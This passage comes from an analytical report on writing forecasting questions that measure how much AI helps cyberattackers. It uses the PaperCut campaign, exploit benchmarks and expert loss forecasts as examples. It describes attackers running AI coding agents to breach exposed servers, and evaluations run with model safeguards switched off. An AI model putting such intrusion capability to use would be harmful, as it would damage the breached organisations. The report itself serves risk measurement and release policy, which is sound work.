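Murray and colleagues, whose core team mostly worked at the research organisation SaferAI, had to be more specific because they wanted to estimate yearly losses in dollars. They built nine models, each with its own attacker, target and method. They graded attackers from OC1 (amateur hackers) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

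| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Businesses with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | The same | Data theft using bought passwords |
| OC2 | The same | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to gain access for resale |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding services with traffic |
| OC3 | Small company of this kind | Ransomware through an exposed application |
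| OC3 | Large company of this kind | The same |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage, moving from office computers to industrial controls |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | The same |
| OC5 | Government, defence or communications | Espionage with malware that changes its form |

Only the two ransomware models specify a flaw in an exposed application as the way in, so bug discovery matters most directly there. The small and large ransomware models share an attacker and a method, as do the small and large infrastructure models. Comparing the models within each pair shows whether AI lets the same attacker take on a bigger, better-defended victim.

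Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of 2025 raised expected losses in seven of their nine scenarios. They found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped weak or strong attackers more, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The nine experts who supplied estimates for one of the scenarios disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a given step succeeds. Forecasters may therefore disagree more on a question that depends on the total number of attacks than on one about a single kind of break-in.

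The models also base a target's assumed level of defence on its type. That is reasonable for estimating average losses, but a large company can have an unpatched server, so a forecasting question needs to specify the target's actual defences.

### What a question has to fix

A forecasting question should specify whether it counts systems or organisations. If a dental chain runs 60 clinics with a server in each, an attacker who breaches them all has compromised 60 systems but only one organisation. GreyNoise counted 440 PaperCut installations at 395 identified organisations, plus victims it couldn't identify. A question that asks for a percentage should also state the number of possible victims. One of the PaperCut attacker's early lists had 1,005 addresses, but the attacker kept revising it, so dividing 440 by 1,005 wouldn't give a reliable success rate.

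If a forecasting question depends on whether a target was patched, it should specify as of what date. Kovacs (2026), in *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day*, reported that attackers were already exploiting the software when PaperCut warned its customers, so anyone breached before then might have installed every available update. A clear rule would specify how long a fix must have been public before the attacker got in, and whether a partial fix counts.

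A count of unpatched systems should also account for mitigations. Millions of servers lacked the PHP2Shell fix, but address randomisation stopped most early attacks. In the PaperCut campaign, a Cloudflare web application firewall stopped the attacker on at least one server that had looked vulnerable. Including such systems in the question changes both the number at risk and the chance of breaching each one.

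A forecasting question needs a condition for active defenders separate from the one for mitigations. The criteria might require staff to watch the network around the clock and have authority to disconnect machines.

The attacker's skill, budget and access to AI matter too. ExploitGym's main tests used models with their safeguards off. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, these blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts under ordinary instructions, 88.2% of them before the model used any tools. A question about what a model can do might therefore resolve Yes even if an ordinary customer couldn't get the model to do it.

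The hardest part is establishing what the attacker would have achieved without AI, because nobody can rerun a real attack. Volunteers in a controlled trial are a poor substitute for a ransomware gang. A panel of experienced investigators could judge what the attacker would probably have achieved with conventional tools. The resolution would then depend partly on opinion, but without the comparison the question would be about whether attackers used AI rather than how much it helped them.

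The criteria must also specify which steps AI performed. For a question about discovery alone, AI must have found a flaw that the attacker didn't already know about, and people or ordinary tools must have done the rest. The PaperCut case wouldn't count, because the attacker downloaded the maker's advisory and compared the patched and unpatched versions of the software.

A forecasting question that sets a threshold for harm has to specify the kind of harm. The PaperCut campaign would pass a threshold of 100 victims if the question counted breached servers (440), stolen passwords (280) or stolen system secrets (147), but not if it counted takeovers of a whole network (12). Nobody could settle a question about financial losses yet, because GreyNoise didn't know what the attacker meant to do with the access.

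Finally, somebody has to be able to tell that AI was involved. Investigators could tell in the PaperCut case largely because the attacker was careless. The security company Hunt.io reconstructed the operation in *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit* from file directories that the attacker had left open to the internet. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes recovered notes that read like a coding agent's working memory, with finished tasks, obstacles and ideas to try next.

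AI providers can sometimes see misuse directly. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a state-linked hacking group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computers and deletes the files leaves much less evidence. A question could therefore resolve No because investigators missed the attacker's use of AI, so the deadline for evidence should be several months later than the deadline for attacks.

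### Three draft questions

This draft is about soft targets:

> Will one attacker use AI to break into at least 300 organisations within 14 days during 2027, through exposed servers whose owners had not installed an available fix? A server counts if anyone on the internet could reach it and the fix had been public for at least 24 hours. Partial fixes do not count. The server may have any mitigations or monitoring. The attacker may be anyone except an authorised tester, must have run code on each server, and must have used AI agents for most of the break-ins. It does not matter who found the flaw. Each organisation counts once. Three independent incident investigators must agree that, without AI, the same attacker would probably have breached fewer than half as many organisations in that time. Investigators must publish direct evidence of AI use, such as recovered files or a provider's records,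 by 30 June 2028.

The next one names a class of hardened targets, using the port from the previous section:

> Will an attacker using AI stop cargo handling for at least 24 hours at one of the world's 50 busiest container ports during 2027? The ranking must be published before the question opens. A port counts if an independent audit in the previous 12 months found that it installed critical fixes within 14 days, used standard mitigations and two-factor authentication, and had security staff watching its network around the clock. A precautionary shutdown counts if a real break-in prompted it. The attacker may be anyone except an authorised tester. AI must have found a flaw, written an exploit or carried out part of the intrusion. Three independent incident investigators must agree that the attack would probably have failed without AI. The evidence rules are the same as for exposed servers.

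Some ports would have to share confidential audits with whoever resolves this question. If few agreed, the question could in practice cover far fewer than 50 ports.

The last draft has no target population:

> Will AI give cyberattackers significant uplift by 31 December 2027? This resolves Yes if a government agency or an established security company publicly says that AI has significantly increased what attackers can do.

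### How the drafts handle real cases

The table shows how each draft would resolve if its dates had covered the case in question.

| Case | Exposed servers | Hardened ports | No population |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut campaign | Probably Yes | No | Yes |
| Google's two-factor bypass case | No | No | Disputed |
| Zero Energy | No | No | Disputed |

The PaperCut attacker meets the exposed-server question's threshold of 300 but would not meet a threshold of 500. The improved patch came out on a Friday and the first real break-in was the next Monday evening, so the fix had been public for more than the required 24 hours. A seven-day requirement would have excluded the whole campaign.

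The investigators' judgement is less certain. The attacker broke into a real server less than four hours after downloading the patch, which suggests that AI saved a lot of work. But conventional scripts can also attack hundreds of servers quickly once someone has written the exploit. A panel would probably say Yes, though a reasonable investigator might disagree.

The port question resolves No for PaperCut because GreyNoise reported nothing like a port closure. The question that names no target population resolves Yes because GreyNoise said publicly that language models let attackers move at greater speed and scale. A reader who saw only the second answer might take it as evidence about ports.

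The exposed-server question resolves No for the two-factor bypass because no victims are known and because the flaw was a zero-day, so the owners had no fix to install. A question restricted to systems whose owners haven't installed an available fix therefore leaves out newly found logic flaws, for which discovery alone is most useful.

If the question specifies no target population, its wording allows a resolver either to count the criminals' new ability as significant uplift or to require actual break-ins, which Google may have prevented.

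Zero Energy doesn't count for the exposed-server or port question, because testers attacked a simulated company. The AI Security Institute calls the result a rapid advance in cyber capability, which might be enough for a Yes on the question that names no population. But the test didn't include a comparison without AI.

If the port question accepted simulations, Zero Energy would still fail it, because the network had no security team. If the question also dropped the requirement for a security team, the result would be much closer to a Yes, though people could still argue about the out-of-date patches and the setup error. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run used about $50 of computing, so cost would not be much of an objection.

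### How the mix of targets changes the answer

Even when everyone agrees on the test results, the headline number depends on the mix of targets. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the bugs with mitigations off and about 5.0% with them on. If *u* is the share of systems without mitigations, the blended rate is

blended success rate = *u* × 17.5% + (1 − *u*) × 5.0%

If 60% of systems are unprotected, this gives 10.5% + 2.0% = 12.5%. If 10% are unprotected, it gives 1.75% + 4.5%, or about 6.3%. The model appears twice as dangerous in the first population, even though its abilities are the same in both.

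GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the bugs with mitigations off and 2.3% with them on. The same calculation for this model shows how misleading such figures can be.

| Model | 60% unprotected | 10% unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 3.4% |

Mythos Preview beats GPT-5.5 whether mitigations are on or off. But if one company reported GPT-5.5's success rate on mostly unprotected systems and another reported Mythos Preview's on mostly protected ones, GPT-5.5 would look stronger, at 9.0% to Mythos Preview's 6.3%. A rate that combines protected and unprotected systems could also fall even as AI improved, if more owners turned mitigations on.

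These figures illustrate the effect of weighting and are not estimates of how often real attacks succeed. The percentages are shares of a chosen set of bugs, while the weights are shares of systems. A real attacker would also use the bug that works best instead of picking one at random. ExploitGym gave agents only one attempt per task and included no Windows, iPhone or Android targets, and its method of rerunning tasks probably makes the 5.0% too low. Nobody has shown that 60% or 10% is the share of unprotected systems in any real population.

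The rates are also out of date. In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported that a version of GPT-5.5 specialised in security work scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 itself scored 25.95%. GPT-5.5 had scored only about half as much in the original study, presumably because the test conditions differed. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%.

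Scores on Irregular's tests of real software and hardware also depend on the mix of challenges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none at the top level. The average across the four levels, weighted equally, is 33%, about half the score on easy challenges alone. The model also did better on "hard" challenges than on "medium" ones, so a label such as "hardened" is a poor substitute for a checkable list of protections.

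### One question or two

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that AI causes a mass compromise of unpatched servers next year and a 10% chance that it causes a serious breach of hardened infrastructure. If the two events are independent, a question that resolves Yes if either happens has a 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91% chance of resolving Yes.

If the combined question resolved Yes, a port's owners would learn almost nothing. Their estimate for hardened infrastructure would rise only from 10% to about 11% (0.10 / 0.91). With a separate question for each target, they would know whether the hardened one had been successfully attacked.

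Forecasters can also combine a pair of success rates into one rate for any population once somebody has estimated the weights, but they can't recover the pair from the blended rate alone. A blended rate of 12.5% could come from Mythos Preview's two rates with 60% of systems unprotected, or from a model that succeeds 12.5% of the time whether or not systems have mitigations. The second model would worry the owner of a hardened network far more.

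A single question has the advantage that it needs only one set of criteria and doesn't divide a small crowd of forecasters. If the aim is to estimate total losses and the weights are well known, one number may be all a reader needs. Someone budgeting for insurance claims, for example, may not need to know which clinics were unpatched.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to produce 75 questions about AI risk. They then estimated each question's value of information for a forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The same approach could help decide which cyber questions are worth asking, by comparing how much a Yes or No would change a particular decision. If a port would buy the same protection after either answer, the question has little value for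 the port, however precise its wording.

### Which population suits which purpose

To forecast losses from crime, a question should cover the organisations that criminals attack, weighted by how much each kind of victim is likely to lose. Many of these organisations are soft targets. Counting servers would give too much weight to abandoned websites that hold nothing of value.

In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

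| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Comparing the scenarios is much more useful for measuring uplift than a single forecast. Reported losses grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. Even the rapid scenario implies growth of only about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, so rising losses alone wouldn't show that AI had caused the increase. The slow scenario still includes AI, so the 52% difference between the scenarios in 2031 covers only the additional effect of faster AI progress.

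Many respondents expected deception through deepfakes and personalised messages to drive future losses, so the FBI total is a poor measure of what bug discovery contributes. A better question for that purpose would count only losses from intrusions that began with a software flaw, and would separate new flaws from those with an available fix.

For national security, a forecasting question should list systems whose failure would affect the whole country, such as ports, power companies and land registries, together with the suppliers they depend on. The list should include systems that fail a security audit, because state hackers have often reached strategic targets through neglected equipment, and a port's customers suffer whether the attacker defeated its defences or found that it had none. The port question should therefore drop the audit requirement and record the port's defences as a separate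 result. The panel's other forecasts are too broad to help here. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, but the event could be a cyberattack, an error in a control system or something else.

A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. Attackers can breach many soft targets without it, so hardened targets are usually the better test of a new frontier model. The forecasting question should also include the audit. OpenAI used a threshold based on hardened targets for Astra. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards, and initially gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

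Soft targets matter more for release decisions when a developer plans to publish a model's weights or offer it cheaply with few safeguards. A small improvement in each attack could add up across thousands of attackers, including those who could never have attacked a hardened network. The exposed-server question suits that decision better if its comparison is changed from "without AI" to "with the models already available".

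Ideally, the company would ask forecasters how many breaches there would be if it released the model and how many if it didn't. It could check only one of those forecasts afterwards, because it will either release the model or hold it back.
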